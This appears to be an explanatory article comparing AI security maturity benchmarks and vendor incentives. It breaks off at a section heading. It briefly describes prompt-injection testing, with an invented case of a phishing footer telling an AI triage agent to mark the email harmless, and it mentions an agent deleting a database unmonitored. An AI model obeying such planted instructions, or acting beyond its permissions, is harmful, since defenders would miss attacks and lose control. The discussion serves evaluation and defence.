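# Shared benchmarks of AI security maturity and their use across competing vendors

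## What these benchmarks measure and what comparing vendors requires

An AI security maturity benchmark is a scale, usually with four or five levels, for rating many organisations or products. Some of these scales grade how well a company protects the AI systems it runs, and others grade how much of a security team's work AI does. Professional bodies, research institutes and security companies have published a good number of them since 2023. A buyer might use the results to choose between two rival firms that offer much the same service, but if one reports level 4 and the other level 3, the gap may not mean anything. Most of the scales were written for organisations that want to find and fix their own weak spots, rather than for buyers.

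### The basic terms

A maturity model describes, in stages, how a capability develops. The US Department of Energy, which maintains one for general cybersecurity, describes such a model as a set of indicators of an organisation's capability and progress in a particular field. For example, a small maturity model could cover how a company closes accounts when staff leave. At the lowest level, somebody may or may not remember to tell the IT department. At the middle level, the company has a written checklist but no automation. At the highest level, the personnel system closes the accounts automatically and somebody checks every month that it worked. A control is a specific safeguard, such as a rule that disables a leaver's login on the last working day. A benchmark is a common measure that lets a reader compare several firms' results. The median number of hours between a departure and the closing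 of the last account could be a benchmark for forty companies if they all counted it the same way.

People also use "benchmark" more loosely, to mean any standard for judging something. The US Department of Energy uses the word both ways: an organisation can use a model as a benchmark to judge itself, and firms can benchmark against each other once many of them use the model and share anonymised results. The Department's online tool doesn't collect results, because the answers never leave the user's computer, so any comparison depends on firms volunteering their scores.

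### From software contractors to AI agents

The five-level maturity scale grew out of a procurement problem in 1986, when the US Air Force wanted a consistent way to tell which contractors could deliver software. It turned to the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University and to MITRE, a non-profit research corporation. Humphrey (1992), in *Introduction to Software Process Improvement*, recounts how the joint team wrote a list of yes-no questions and a framework for ranking the answers, which the SEI expanded in 1991 into the Capability Maturity Model (CMM). Models for software security followed in 2008 and 2009. The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) is descriptive. McGraw, in *BSIMM*, says that it reflects what firms do and is not a how-to guide. OpenSAMM, whose launch announcement Dark Reading (2009) carried, is prescriptive and sets goals in sequence.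 It is now the Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM) of OWASP, a non-profit body for software security. The levels mean different things in the two models. OWASP SAMM's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) compared to Software Assurance Maturity Model* explains that level 3 in SAMM stands for comprehensive mastery, while a level 3 activity in BSIMM is one that assessors seldom observe. A level 3 activity in BSIMM is therefore not necessarily better than a more common activity at a lower level.

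Both families have produced maturity models for AI. *The MITRE AI Maturity Model and Organizational Assessment Tool Guide* (Bloedorn, Kotras and colleagues, 2023) presents a five-level model of AI adoption that draws partly on CMMI, the CMM's successor. OWASP derived an AI Maturity Assessment from SAMM in August 2025, according to Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* (2026). Darktrace, a vendor of AI-based security products, offered a scale in January 2026. The SANS Institute, a security training company, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, released theirs eight days apart in May, and OWASP followed on 3 June with a model for AI agents, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reported. The SEI itself returned to the field that month with a model of AI adoption, after its developers had reviewed more than 100 existing AI maturity efforts,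 according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU’s Software Engineering Institute and Accenture Release New Framework To Help Organizations*. The older line also continues, and Black Duck (2026) published the sixteenth BSIMM, which includes 111 organisations, in February. Some of the new models are still very rough. Mogull (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)*, reports over 600 public comments on the structure of the Cloud Security Alliance's model, but the public had not reviewed the specific indicators that decide a firm's level when the Alliance released it.

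### Three things under one name

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) grades a security programme, meaning the policies, people, processes and tools an organisation uses to protect itself. Its twelve categories cover matters such as who may approve a new AI service, whether each AI agent has its own identity and permissions, and whether there is a plan for when an agent goes wrong. Meeting an indicator suggests that an organisation is at or near a level, but the Alliance notes that this is not conclusive. An organisation with a good programme can still have a serious breach. Humphrey drew a related distinction for software in 1992 between capability, which is what a process can be expected to produce, and performance on a given day, which also depends on many other factors.

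A second kind of scale grades how much a security team relies on AI. *Introducing the AI Maturity Model for Cybersecurity* (Iddya, 2026) sets out Darktrace's five levels, from L0, where analysts do nearly everything by hand, to L4, where AI agents perform most security tasks and decisions and people keep only high-level oversight. Iddya links higher levels to results such as lower risk and faster response. But the model defines the levels by how much the team trusts AI to do, and a team can hand almost everything to a poor system. The Cloud Security Alliance explicitly excludes this subject from its own model, calling it "a different model for a different day".

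The third object is the AI model or agent itself, and how well it withstands attack. Testers measure this by attacking it, for instance by prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in material the agent will read and count how often it obeys them. The result applies only to one version of one model inside one harness, the surrounding software that supplies tools, instructions and data. A programme-level grade cannot substitute for this result. The Cloud Security Alliance leaves the security of particular AI projects to two companion documents, a catalogue of controls and a questionnaire in which a provider attests to the controls it has. Even these documents record only which safeguards are in place and do not measure how well a system resists attack.

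An invented supplier, Larkfield, shows how a vendor can score well on two of the three and badly on the third. Larkfield sells an AI product that investigates alerts for a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for attacks and responds to them. The company keeps a register of all its AI systems, names an owner for each agent and rehearses its incident plan, and an assessor puts its programme at level 4 of 5. Its product closes nine alerts in ten with no human involved, so installing it moves a customer straight towards the top of a reliance scale. Then a tester sends a phishing email with a footer instructing any AI reader to mark the message as harmless. The agent follows the instruction in 40 trials out of 100. Larkfield can still truthfully advertise high AI security maturity, based on its own programme and its customers' reliance on the product. But that reliance leaves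 customers worse off, because their analysts no longer look at the alerts that the agent has closed. A rival with almost no written policies might sell an agent that ignores the instruction every time.

Publishers differ on whether to separate protecting AI from using AI in defence. *SANS AI Security Maturity Model* (Cochran, 2026) combines its pillars for these two areas, along with governance, into one overall stage. That suits a head of security who is responsible for all of them, but it can make two firms with opposite strengths look alike. The US standards agency NIST, in a draft profile open for comment until 30 January 2026, lists securing AI systems and AI-enabled defence as separate focus areas and adds a third, thwarting attackers who use AI. NIST pictures the areas as overlapping circles, which seems right because a firm that defends itself with AI has one more AI system to secure.

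Adoption models add to the confusion because they measure how well a business uses AI in general. Security and privacy together make up one of the twenty dimensions in the MITRE model. Security is one of eight domains in the model the CMMI Institute launched in 2026, according to ISACA, the institute's parent body. A business could reach a high overall level on either model and still have weak security.

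### Four uses, and the evidence each one needs

The least demanding use of these benchmarks is self-improvement, for which a rough self-assessment is enough. SANS Institute's *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026) has fifteen questions and takes about ten minutes, and the Cloud Security Alliance suggests half an hour for a first pass through its categories. If the scorer is equally generous each year, the results still show change, and nobody gains much by cheating. Humphrey came to see self-improvement as the whole point of the CMM, although the framework began with the Air Force trying to rank its contractors. In InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 20*, he insists that it was never meant to measure an organisation, only to motivate people to think about how they work, and that refining it for precision was a mistake.

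Comparison with peers requires more, because a scorer's leniency no longer cancels out. If one firm's scorer is lenient and another's is strict, two identical programmes can receive different scores. Firms need a shared reading of the questions and enough similar firms in the data. Demand for such comparison is strong. Glas (2023), in *Benchmarking Update*, reports that 69% of answers to a 2022 SAMM questionnaire rated its importance at seven out of ten or higher. But little data has been available. The first release of pooled SAMM data, in June 2024, held 25 data sets, and OWASP SAMM acknowledged that large organisations had provided most of the data. OWASP SAMM says its first benchmark report draws on 30 assessments. A small company that compares itself with that average learns mainly how it differs from large ones.

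Once a buyer uses the score to choose a supplier, suppliers have a financial incentive to score highly. The SEI recognised this early and kept two separate procedures: a confidential "assessment", carried out largely by the organisation's own staff, and a "capability evaluation" of a bidder, which was much closer to an audit. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) describes assessments as open and collaborative, and evaluations as dependent on a documented trail showing what the firm actually did. It warns that training for one does not prepare a team for the other. Humphrey estimated that preparing for and performing each evaluation site visit took two weeks or more of a qualified team's time, and advised buyers to reserve evaluations for large or critical systems and for bidders still in serious contention.

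Humphrey also addressed the worry that software vendors would tailor their answers to score well. He wrote that trained evaluators easily spotted this, because a well-run project leaves approvals and meeting minutes that a badly run one cannot imitate, and that they had quickly caught the few firms that tried. But he could count only the attempts that someone caught. He was also writing when faking two years of minutes took a great deal of human labour, and a language model can now draft them in an afternoon. His defence applies only to site visits where evaluators can inspect documents, not to schemes that rely on a questionnaire alone.

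Regulators and insurers need the strongest evidence, but publishers offer them much the same instrument as other users. OWASP SAMM's *From Maturity to Mastery* (2026) lists negotiating cheaper cyber insurance premiums among the uses of its scorecards, next to gap analysis. The SANS Institute (2026) promises "audit-defensible evidence" to firms under scrutiny from regulators, customers or partners. A buyer can ask a supplier more questions before signing, and bears the loss from misjudging it. A regulator has to hold every firm to one threshold and defend a refusal to the firm that failed. An insurer has to put a price on the level, which makes sense only if firms at level 4 lose less money than firms at level 3 by an amount that somebody can estimate, and that could be untrue even if the scores are honest and thoroughly audited.

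### Conditions for a fair comparison

Scores are comparable when the same score means the same thing for different vendors. This matters equally for vendors of security products that use AI and for vendors of AI systems that their buyers must secure. Comparability requires six conditions to hold.

1. The scores describe the same object. A grade for Larkfield's programme and an attack-test result for a rival's agent answer different questions, even if both firms print "AI security maturity" above the number.

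2. The scope is the same. Paulk and colleagues point out that "organisation" can mean a profit centre, a site or everyone under one senior manager, and that a team which looks at a whole division may reach different findings from a team which looks at one product line inside it. They call comparison without that context "problematic". OWASP SAMM advises newcomers to start small, perhaps with a single team or application. This is sensible for a beginner, but it also leaves a vendor free to grade its best team and let customers take the number for the company's. The Cloud Security Alliance adds a newer complication. It tags its indicators by type of deployment, so a firm that only buys AI as an outside service can drop those that concern models it would host itself, and two firms at level 3 may have faced different lists. When the object is a product, scope extends to the model version, the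 settings and the harness.

3. The standard of evidence is the same. Organisations can apply OWASP's AI Maturity Assessment through light questionnaires or through detailed audits, as Tripwire describes it, and both routes lead to the same three levels. The SANS Institute puts the danger bluntly: a company of 30 people at a documented Stage 2 is in better shape than an enterprise that claims Stage 3 and cannot prove it. Cochran accordingly caps the marks for undocumented claims, which at least narrows the gap between the careful and the boastful.

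4. The scores come from the same period and the same edition of the model. The Cloud Security Alliance considers yearly reassessment reasonable, yet Mogull writes that AI capabilities change weekly and expects to revise the indicators as firms report back. Scores ten months apart may therefore describe different products under different rules. The SEI's developers ran into the same trouble in the 1980s, when they concluded that no fixed criteria for software could stay valid for long.

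5. The error is known. Paulk and colleagues concede that results may differ even when a team applies the same method twice, and the Cloud Security Alliance calls its levels "qualitative, not quantitative". Neither statement tells a buyer how large a gap has to be before it counts. If a second assessor typically lands half a level away from the first, then 3.2 against 3.5 is noise and 2 against 4 probably is not. Attack tests have an error too, though it is easier to work out. Suppose Larkfield's agent obeys the hidden instruction in 40 of 100 independent trials and a competitor's agent in 45. The standard error of the difference is about seven percentage points, so a gap of five could easily be chance.

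6. No vendor chooses its own questions. The Cloud Security Alliance lets an organisation replace an indicator with one that suits it better, so long as the substitute represents the same maturity. For self-improvement that is a sensible freedom, but in a contest each entrant would be setting part of its own exam. In the capability evaluations of the 1990s, the agency buying the software selected which of a bidder's projects to inspect, but it picked from a set of submitted candidates, and a bidder who drew up that set could leave out its worst work. Writing the scale gives a vendor more power still. Darktrace built its levels on experience from nearly 10,000 deployments of its own products, and Iddya reserves L3 and L4 for "specialized" agent systems while placing generative AI agents that need manual checking at L2. A competitor whose product runs on a general-purpose language model would,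 by accepting that scale, risk conceding the top two levels before anyone had tested anything.

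## How current maturity models turn answers into levels

The five models compared here appeared between August 2025 and June 2026. The SANS Institute's model is the easiest to check because readers can repeat the arithmetic that produces its result. The others rely more on the assessor's judgement, and most do not give a single overall grade.

### Fifteen answers and three pillars

The SANS Institute groups its fifteen questions into three pillars of five. Protect covers securing the AI systems a firm runs, Utilize covers using AI to detect and respond to attacks, and Govern covers policy, risk and oversight. The firm scores itself from 0 to 5 on every question, and SANS describes what earns each score. On the question about AI agents' credentials, a firm earns 0 or 1 if its agents borrow the logins of people or other services, and 2 if some agents have their own logins. A 3 requires a distinct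 identity, limited access and a documented human owner for every agent. A 4 also requires the firm to replace credentials and retire old ones automatically, and a 5 requires that agents receive permissions only at the moment they need them.

Most of the other questions use a similar scale, with 3 for a complete and documented practice, 4 for measurement or automation, and 5 for continuous adjustment. But on four questions, a 5 depends partly on the firm's standing in the industry. For a 5 on governance structure, outsiders must recognise the firm's governance and the firm must influence industry standards. For a 5 on workforce training, its expertise must attract people from elsewhere and it must mentor other organisations. A vendor with twelve employees could protect its customers very well and still never score above 4 on these questions.

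SANS also says that a firm should give itself at most 2 if it can describe what it does but cannot point to a document, policy or metric. This removes the easiest way to inflate a score, but firms score themselves in a web form, so a dishonest firm can ignore the limit. The limit also makes a score of 2 ambiguous. One vendor may have given half its agents their own logins and documented this properly, while another has done it for every agent and documented nothing. Both score 2, although the first has months of engineering left and the second needs only an afternoon to write the documentation.

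Cycode, which sells security tools for software development, proposes a stricter rule for any maturity model. For every claim, the firm being assessed names a piece of evidence and a person who can produce it within one business day. If no such evidence exists, the firm leaves the answer blank. For example, a firm that claims to have an inventory of its AI would need a dated export listing its coding assistants, models and other components. Cycode's own product generates such exports, so the company gains if the rule is widely adopted. The rule is still good for comparing vendors, because a blank always means that no evidence was shown, whereas a score of 2 might reflect a real but partial safeguard.

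SANS then gives each pillar a score from 0 to 5 and combines the three with weights that depend on the firm's industry. Cochran (2026), in *SANS AI Security Maturity Model™ eBook*, puts the default weights at 35% each for Protect and Govern and 30% for Utilize:

weighted score = 0.35 × Protect + 0.30 × Utilize + 0.35 × Govern

Govern's weight rises to 40% for government and defence and to 45% for education and research. Each firm picks its own industry profile, and this choice can decide which of two vendors scores higher when they are close and have opposite strengths. For example, one vendor might score 4 in Protect, 4 in Utilize and 2.8 in Govern, while its rival scores 3, 3 and 4.2. With the same answers, the first vendor leads by 3.58 to 3.42 under the default weights and trails by 3.46 to 3.54 under the education weights. If SANS rounds to the nearest whole stage, each would be at Stage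 4 under the profile that favours it and at Stage 3 under the other. To compare suppliers, a buyer would have to apply one profile to all of them, preferably the one that fits the buyer's own risks.

If a pillar's score is the average of its five answers, each question in Protect or Govern makes up 7% of the default weighted score, and each question in Utilize makes up 6%. The questions on the security team's AI skills and on training for the wider workforce therefore account for 13% together. SANS is a training company, and its results page offers an adviser to plan training that closes a firm's gaps. I don't see this as bad faith, because skills do matter to security. But a vendor with strong automatic safeguards and an untrained sales force will lose marks for something a buyer may not care about.

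### Two caps that act as one

After the weighting, SANS applies two limits to the overall stage. The Governance Floor Rule caps it at one stage above the Govern pillar, and the Minimum Pillar Rule caps it at one stage above the lowest pillar. SANS wants to stop a firm with excellent AI-powered detection and no governance from reaching a high stage through averaging.

The Governance Floor Rule adds nothing to the Minimum Pillar Rule. Govern is one of the three pillars, so the lowest pillar score, m, can't be higher than the Govern score, G. The Minimum Pillar Rule's limit of m + 1 therefore can't be higher than the Governance Floor Rule's limit of G + 1, so any firm within the first limit is also within the second.

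Rounding could create an exception. The questionnaire uses the Govern pillar's "stage" in one rule and the lowest pillar's "score" in the other. Suppose Govern is the lowest pillar at 2.6, and SANS rounds it down to Stage 2 for the governance rule but keeps the decimal for the lowest-pillar rule. The governance rule would then set a limit of 3, and the lowest-pillar rule a limit of 3.6, which might round up to Stage 4. But Cochran uses "score" for both rules, so the difference in wording is probably accidental.

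SANS describes governance as the foundation for the other two pillars, yet under the default profile Govern has the same weight as Protect and, in effect, the same cap. SANS would have to tighten the governance rule to give it a separate effect, for instance by capping the overall stage at the Govern stage. A firm with 5 in Protect and Utilize and 3 in Govern would then drop from Stage 4 to Stage 3.

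The Minimum Pillar Rule has a fairly narrow effect. With equal weights, it lowers the average only when the two stronger pillars' leads over the weakest add up to more than three points. A firm scoring 5, 5 and 3 averages 4.33, which rounds to Stage 4, the stage the cap allows anyway. The rule affects firms with one very weak pillar, which are the firms SANS intended it for.

### What a buyer loses by seeing only the stage

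If the three pillars are weighted equally, a vendor that scores 5, 5 and 2 averages 4, but the cap lowers it to Stage 3. A competitor that scores 3 in every pillar is also placed at Stage 3.

This works well for self-improvement. The lopsided vendor can reach Stage 4 only by raising its weak pillar, and a single point is enough. But Cochran also promotes the model as a way to benchmark where a firm stands, and a buyer who sees two vendors at Stage 3 can't tell that one of them has a serious gap, or where it is.

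Which pillar scored 2 matters a lot to a buyer who wants to connect a vendor's AI agent to its email. A vendor with a 2 in Protect may have an incomplete inventory of its AI systems and may never have tested them deeply against prompt injection. With a 2 in Govern, it may handle an agent's mistakes through its ordinary incident process and be unable to prove who authorised the agent to act. A 2 in Utilize would mean the vendor's own security team makes little use of AI, which the buyer might not mind. In any of these pillars, a vendor could also score 2 because it has good safeguards but hasn't documented them. With equal weights and ordinary rounding, 37 of the 125 possible combinations of whole-number pillar scores from 1 to 5 result in Stage 3.

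A high Utilize score can also raise a vendor's stage. With the default weights, a vendor that scores 3 in Protect, 5 in Utilize and 3 in Govern has a weighted score of 3.6, which rounds to Stage 4. If its Utilize score were 2, its weighted score would be 2.7, which rounds to Stage 3, even though it protects its AI systems equally well in both cases.

Averaging causes the same problem within a pillar. A vendor could score 5 on four of the Protect questions and 0 on agents' credentials, and still average 4 for the pillar. The caps apply only to whole pillars, so this score would not trigger them. Cochran makes identity management for agents, and a documented human owner for each one, mandatory from Stage 3. An assessor would have to enforce that requirement to hold the vendor at Stage 2, because the calculation alone would not do so.

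SANS shows the vendor its pillar scores, its weighted score and its stage before the caps. The vendor can advertise its final stage alone, so a buyer should ask for the rest, along with the fifteen answers and the industry profile. A buyer can also find better evidence to ask for in the question on how well an organisation checks vendors' claims about their AI features. To score 3, an organisation must require adversarial testing results before it buys, and to score 4 it must hold vendors to measured performance standards, but neither score requires it to ask for a vendor's maturity stage.

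An organisation may also choose to stay at a low stage. Cochran recommends Stage 2 for organisations that make minimal use of AI, and Stage 3 or above for most of those that handle regulated data or put AI in front of customers. A buyer could reasonably treat Stage 3 as a minimum for any supplier of an AI product, and pay less attention to how suppliers rank above it. Practitioners tried the model in field assessments, and its reviewers included people from Microsoft, the Cloud Security Alliance and Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. Such a review can improve the questions, but measuring how often assessors agree would require a trial in which they grade the same firms separately.

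### Twelve levels without a total

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM) gives a firm a separate level in each of twelve categories, without weights, averages or caps. Four categories are foundational, such as governance and identity management, and the Alliance advises most programmes to start there. Four cover the AI systems themselves, from the models to the data that flows through them, and four cover continuing processes such as incident response. The levels run from 1 (Initial) to 5 (Efficient). Level 1 has no indicators, because a firm at that level has nothing specific to AI to check. Each higher level has one to three indicators per category, for a total of 48 to 144.

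Each indicator is a short statement of what the firm has achieved, with the types of deployment it applies to and whether software or a person should check it. A companion document explains why meeting the indicator suggests a particular level. Some indicators are not recommendations. For example, the Alliance includes one at Level 2 that describes a firm reconciling three sources by hand, because it separates firms with a repeatable routine from those with a defined process.

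The companion document also lists the evidence an assessor should look at, such as logs, configurations, registry entries and training records. This list does more for comparability than any of the Alliance's other choices. Two assessors who inspect the same kinds of record are more likely to agree than two who rely on interviews, and an automated check should produce the same result whoever runs it. However, most of the governance and process indicators need human review. After the half-hour first pass, the Alliance directs a firm to check the indicators in the categories where it is working towards a target, so the twelve levels may mix careful findings with quick impressions.

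Qualitative levels make vendors harder to rank but protect readers from false precision. The Alliance warns that the step from Level 4 to Level 5 is often steep, and that the extra protection often doesn't justify the cost. The levels are therefore ordered but not evenly spaced, and an average would treat them as if they were. A vendor at Level 5 in monitoring and Level 3 in data security is not equivalent to one at Level 4 in both. Without an average, a buyer can call one vendor clearly ahead only if it is at least as high in every category. That will be rare among serious competitors, so the buyer will usually have to decide which categories matter most for the purchase.

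The freedom to substitute indicators undermines comparison more, because two vendors at Level 4 in incident response may have done quite different things to get there. A firm can check a replacement against the written rationale for the original indicator, but it is judging its own substitute. A group of buyers could fix this by requiring every vendor to use the standard list, or by asking vendors to disclose and explain every replacement.

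The deployment types are a fairer kind of flexibility. The Alliance distinguishes firms that run a model on their own infrastructure, firms that use one through a cloud provider's managed service, and firms that buy directly from an AI provider or use AI features inside another product. A firm in the last group has no training cluster to secure, but the risk has only moved to a supplier. If Larkfield rents its language model and a competitor hosts its own, a buyer comparing their levels also needs to know how well Larkfield's provider secures the model. The Alliance's category for assessing providers and its controls questionnaire can both help.

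The Alliance also insists that there is no correct level. It suggests Level 3 to 4 in the foundational and structural categories for many enterprises, and Level 2 to 3 as a starting point for smaller organisations or those new to AI. A 200-person software company with two AI integrations could be at Level 3 and a global bank at Level 4, and both levels could be appropriate. The higher level therefore can't be read as the better decision. A buyer can still set a minimum for its own purposes, such as Level 4 in identity management for any supplier whose agents can log in to the buyer's systems. A minimum relies less on the scale than a ranking does, because the buyer needs to trust only one boundary between levels.

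The Alliance assumes that the firm already runs an ordinary security programme based on a standard such as ISO/IEC 27001, and the AISMM covers only what AI changes. A vendor could have good AISMM levels and badly patched office computers, so the buyer needs separate evidence on ordinary security.

### OWASP's assessment and its grid

OWASP's AI Maturity Assessment, from August 2025, has eight domains and three levels. According to Tripwire, the domains include fairness, transparency and privacy as well as secure design, testing and operations, so a vendor's results could look good largely because of its ethics policies.

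Each domain has several practices, and each practice has two streams, one for creating and promoting a policy or process and one for measuring and improving it. Security Careers Help's *Building Trustworthy AI* explains that assessors answer yes-no questions about the criteria at each level. A practice reaches a level only if it meets all the criteria up to that level, and a plus sign marks partial progress towards the next. For example, a vendor that meets all the level 1 criteria for a practice and half the level 2 criteria scores 1+ for that practice.

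Under the SANS method, a vendor can make up for a missing safeguard with high marks elsewhere in the pillar. OWASP's rule doesn't allow this within a practice, so a buyer who sees level 2 knows that nothing at levels 1 and 2 is missing, provided the answers are true. But a trivial "no" holds a vendor back as much as a serious one. Yes-no answers also force assessors to decide how to score a safeguard that is mostly in place. If it covers nine systems out of ten, a lenient assessor will answer yes and a strict one will answer no. In OWASP's lightweight version, assessors work from interviews and a review of documents, with little checking, so these differences will often go unnoticed.

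Tripwire recommends the assessment to regulators and auditors as a compliance benchmark, and also praises it because organisations can tailor it to their own regulations and sector. Tailoring undermines the benchmark, because a regulator who receives differently tailored versions no longer has a common measure. Tripwire also notes that tools for testing bias and defending against adversarial attacks are still limited, and that without automation an assessment may stay theoretical. A vendor could honestly answer "yes, we test for this" even if its test finds very little.

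In June 2026 OWASP published a quite different design, the Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model, as part of OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. It is a grid in which one axis is the type of AI agent and the other is how well the organisation governs its agents. Poireault (2026), in *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework*, lists six types of deployment:

- AT0, shadow AI, which staff use without the organisation's knowledge or approval
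- AT1, an assistant inside a vendor's product and fully under the vendor's control
- AT2, an AI platform that works with the organisation's data but cannot run arbitrary code
- AT3, an agent that staff build without programming and that acts on real data
- AT4, an agent that writes and runs code, with privileges on local or cloud systems
- AT5, an agent that the organisation has built itself, controlling its identity, tools and limits

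The other axis in this version has four governance levels. At Level 0 the organisation doesn't recognise that agents pose distinct risks. At Level 1 it runs pilot projects without defined limits on what agents may do. At Level 2 it has formal policies, a named owner and human approval for high-impact decisions, but monitors its agents only periodically. At Level 3 it monitors them continuously, can switch them off, and enforces its policies through software.

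Cycode counts nine deployment tiers and five governance levels in the same model, which gives 45 cells instead of 24. Poireault also says that the deployment axis extends to multi-agent and federated systems, which are missing from the list of six, so the shorter list is probably incomplete. In both versions, an organisation finds the cell for each agent. Green means that governance matches the deployment, yellow means that the people responsible may not have full oversight, and red means that governance is too weak.

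The same governance level can be adequate for one agent and dangerous for another. At Level 2, a periodic check is probably enough for an organisation whose only agent is a vendor's assistant that summarises documents. If the organisation also has an agent that can write code and run it on live systems, it may discover at the next check that this agent deleted a database two weeks earlier. Ariel Fogel, a co-lead of the OWASP report, argues that monitoring systems must keep up with agents, which act at machine speed. According to Cycode, OWASP marks a few combinations as unfit for deployment at any governance level below 3.

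An organisation in a red cell can add controls designed for agents, or it can cut the agent's permissions until its existing controls are enough. Cutting permissions would look like a step backwards on most maturity scales. In SANS's Utilize pillar, for example, the top mark for automated response requires AI agents with authority to carry out basic repairs. Cochran also sets out a Principle of Least Agency, under which a firm should confirm that an agent needs its autonomy before granting it permissions. A firm that followed this principle could lose a mark for deciding that its agents don't need the authority to make repairs.

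A higher deployment number does not necessarily mean greater danger. Shadow AI has the lowest number, but OWASP wants it eliminated because nobody can govern what they don't know about. An in-house agent at AT5 could have much narrower powers than a code-running agent at AT4. Adding or averaging the two coordinates would be meaningless, and OWASP does neither.

The grid can't rank vendors directly, since a product's cell depends on how a customer uses it. One customer may let Larkfield's agent read alerts and recommend a response, while another lets it run scripts on every laptop. But a buyer can use the grid to ask each supplier how much governance its product needs to do the job safely. If a rival's agent can investigate the same alerts with fewer permissions, the buyer needs to do less monitoring of its own, which matters more to the buyer than either vendor's overall stage. However, Cycode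 reports OWASP's view that classifying an organisation's agents takes several quarters, because most organisations lack the tools to find them all.

### A scale from a vendor in the market

Darktrace's *The AI Maturity Model for Cybersecurity* uses a scale from L0 to L4 that covers risk management, threat detection, alert triage and incident response. It describes how investigation might grow from under 25% of alerts at L0 to full analysis by AI systems at L4. Readers who fill in a form can download a white paper and use a self-assessment to find their level.

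Darktrace's level definitions set no minimum for accuracy, response time or any other outcome, although the company says that outcomes define maturity. The levels depend on how far the team trusts the AI and on what kind of AI it is. Suppose a specialised agent misses five of every hundred real attacks, while an agent built on a general-purpose language model misses two. A team would fit L3 if it trusted the specialised agent with specific decisions, but L2 if it used the more accurate agent and sensibly had analysts check its work. Darktrace may be right that generative AI makes more errors than specialised systems, but that is a claim about performance, which testers could check by giving both kinds of product the same alerts.

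Iddya, a senior director of product marketing at Darktrace, says the model is based on real deployments rather than abstract theory or "vendor benchmarks". Deployments of Darktrace's products can reveal a good deal about how its customers adopt AI, but they are poor evidence about teams that chose a competitor or tried Darktrace and left. On its page, the company also concludes that effective AI must be "layered, tailored, and grounded in reality" and then presents its own product as an example. A security team could still use the scale to discuss how much work to hand over to AI.

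A single maturity scale may be too coarse even for planning. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) suggests that teams grant authority to their security agents separately for each kind of action. The team keeps a table with a row for each workflow, recording how much autonomy the agent has, who is accountable for it and when the permission expires. One team might let an agent close phishing alerts by itself but require a person's approval before it disables an employee's account. On Darktrace's scale, that team is partly at L2 and partly at L3 or higher, so any single level would misdescribe one of the two workflows.

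Other publishers also have commercial interests. SANS sells training, the Cloud Security Alliance ties the AISMM to a paid membership programme, and Fogel works for Pillar Security, an AI security vendor. But none of them reserves the top levels for a technique used in their own products. The table compares the five models.

| Model | What it grades | Who wrote it | Evidence it asks for | One number? |
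|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANS AI Security Maturity Model | How a firm protects its AI, uses AI for security and governs AI | Cochran, for a security training company | A document, policy or metric for any mark above 2; the firm applies this limit itself | Yes, a stage from 1 to 5, with pillar scores available |
| AISMM | A security programme's readiness to protect the firm's AI | Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association | Suggested records for each indicator; a quick estimate needs none | No, a level from 1 to 5 in each of twelve categories |
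| OWASP AI Maturity Assessment | Practices across the AI life cycle, including ethics and privacy | OWASP, a non-profit body | Yes-no answers from interviews and documents, or a detailed audit | No, a level up to 3 for each practice |
| OWASP deployment and governance grid | Whether governance is strong enough for a particular agent | OWASP, with a co-lead from a security vendor | The organisation's own classification of its agents and governance | No, a cell for each agent |
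| Darktrace AI Maturity Model | How far a security team relies on AI | Darktrace, a vendor of AI security products | A self-guided assessment | Yes, a level from L0 to L4 |

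## What economic theory predicts about vendors' incentives

Under all five models, vendors can choose whether to take an assessment and whether to publish the result. A shared benchmark therefore compares only the vendors that choose to take part, and buyers need some idea of why the others didn't. Economists have studied the same choice among used-car dealers, restaurants, business schools and bond issuers. The economic models make fairly definite predictions, but some of their assumptions don't hold for AI security products.

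### Why a good vendor should want a test

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, analyzed markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, applied the analysis to security products, using a simple version of Akerlof's example. Of 200 used cars, 100 are good and worth $3,000 each, and 100 are bad and worth $1,000 each. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer the average value, $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price. Buyers then notice that only bad cars are for sale, and the price falls to $1,000.

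If quality varies continuously, the market can disappear entirely. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, and a buyer values any car 50% more than its owner does. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. The average car on offer is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody pays $1,000. The same happens at every other price, so no cars are sold, even though buyers value them more than the owners do.

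Another copy of a software product costs almost nothing to supply, so a vendor with a good product, unlike the owner of a good used car, won't take it off the market. But the vendor may spend less on making the next version good. Anderson and Moore describe this result, in which developers get no reward for strengthening their code because most users can't tell good security from bad. AI SOC products are especially hard to judge. A customer sees the alerts the agent closed but not the attacks it missed, so a quiet month could mean good protection or none.

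Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licences as remedies for buyers' uncertainty about quality. Guarantees work poorly here. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, shows that a warranty can stand in for a description of quality if the chance of failure depends only on the product. The chance of a break-in also depends on who attacks the customer and how careful its staff are, so a vendor that guaranteed against break-ins would be insuring its customers against their own carelessness. As for brand names, Anderson observes that managers often buy products they know to be poor from big-name suppliers to lower their risk of being fired. A good but little-known vendor therefore has the most to gain from a test that buyers believe.

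All of this assumes that vendors know how good their products are. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) argues that sellers of security are as ill-informed as buyers. It cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its own controls as equally effective, however many incidents it had suffered. The survey covered customers, so it doesn't settle what vendors know, but the doubt is reasonable for AI agents. Larkfield can't be sure how its agent will treat a hidden instruction that nobody has tried yet, and the supplier of its language model may change the model next month. A test would then produce new information, and Larkfield can't predict whether the result will be favorable.

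### Why silence should look bad

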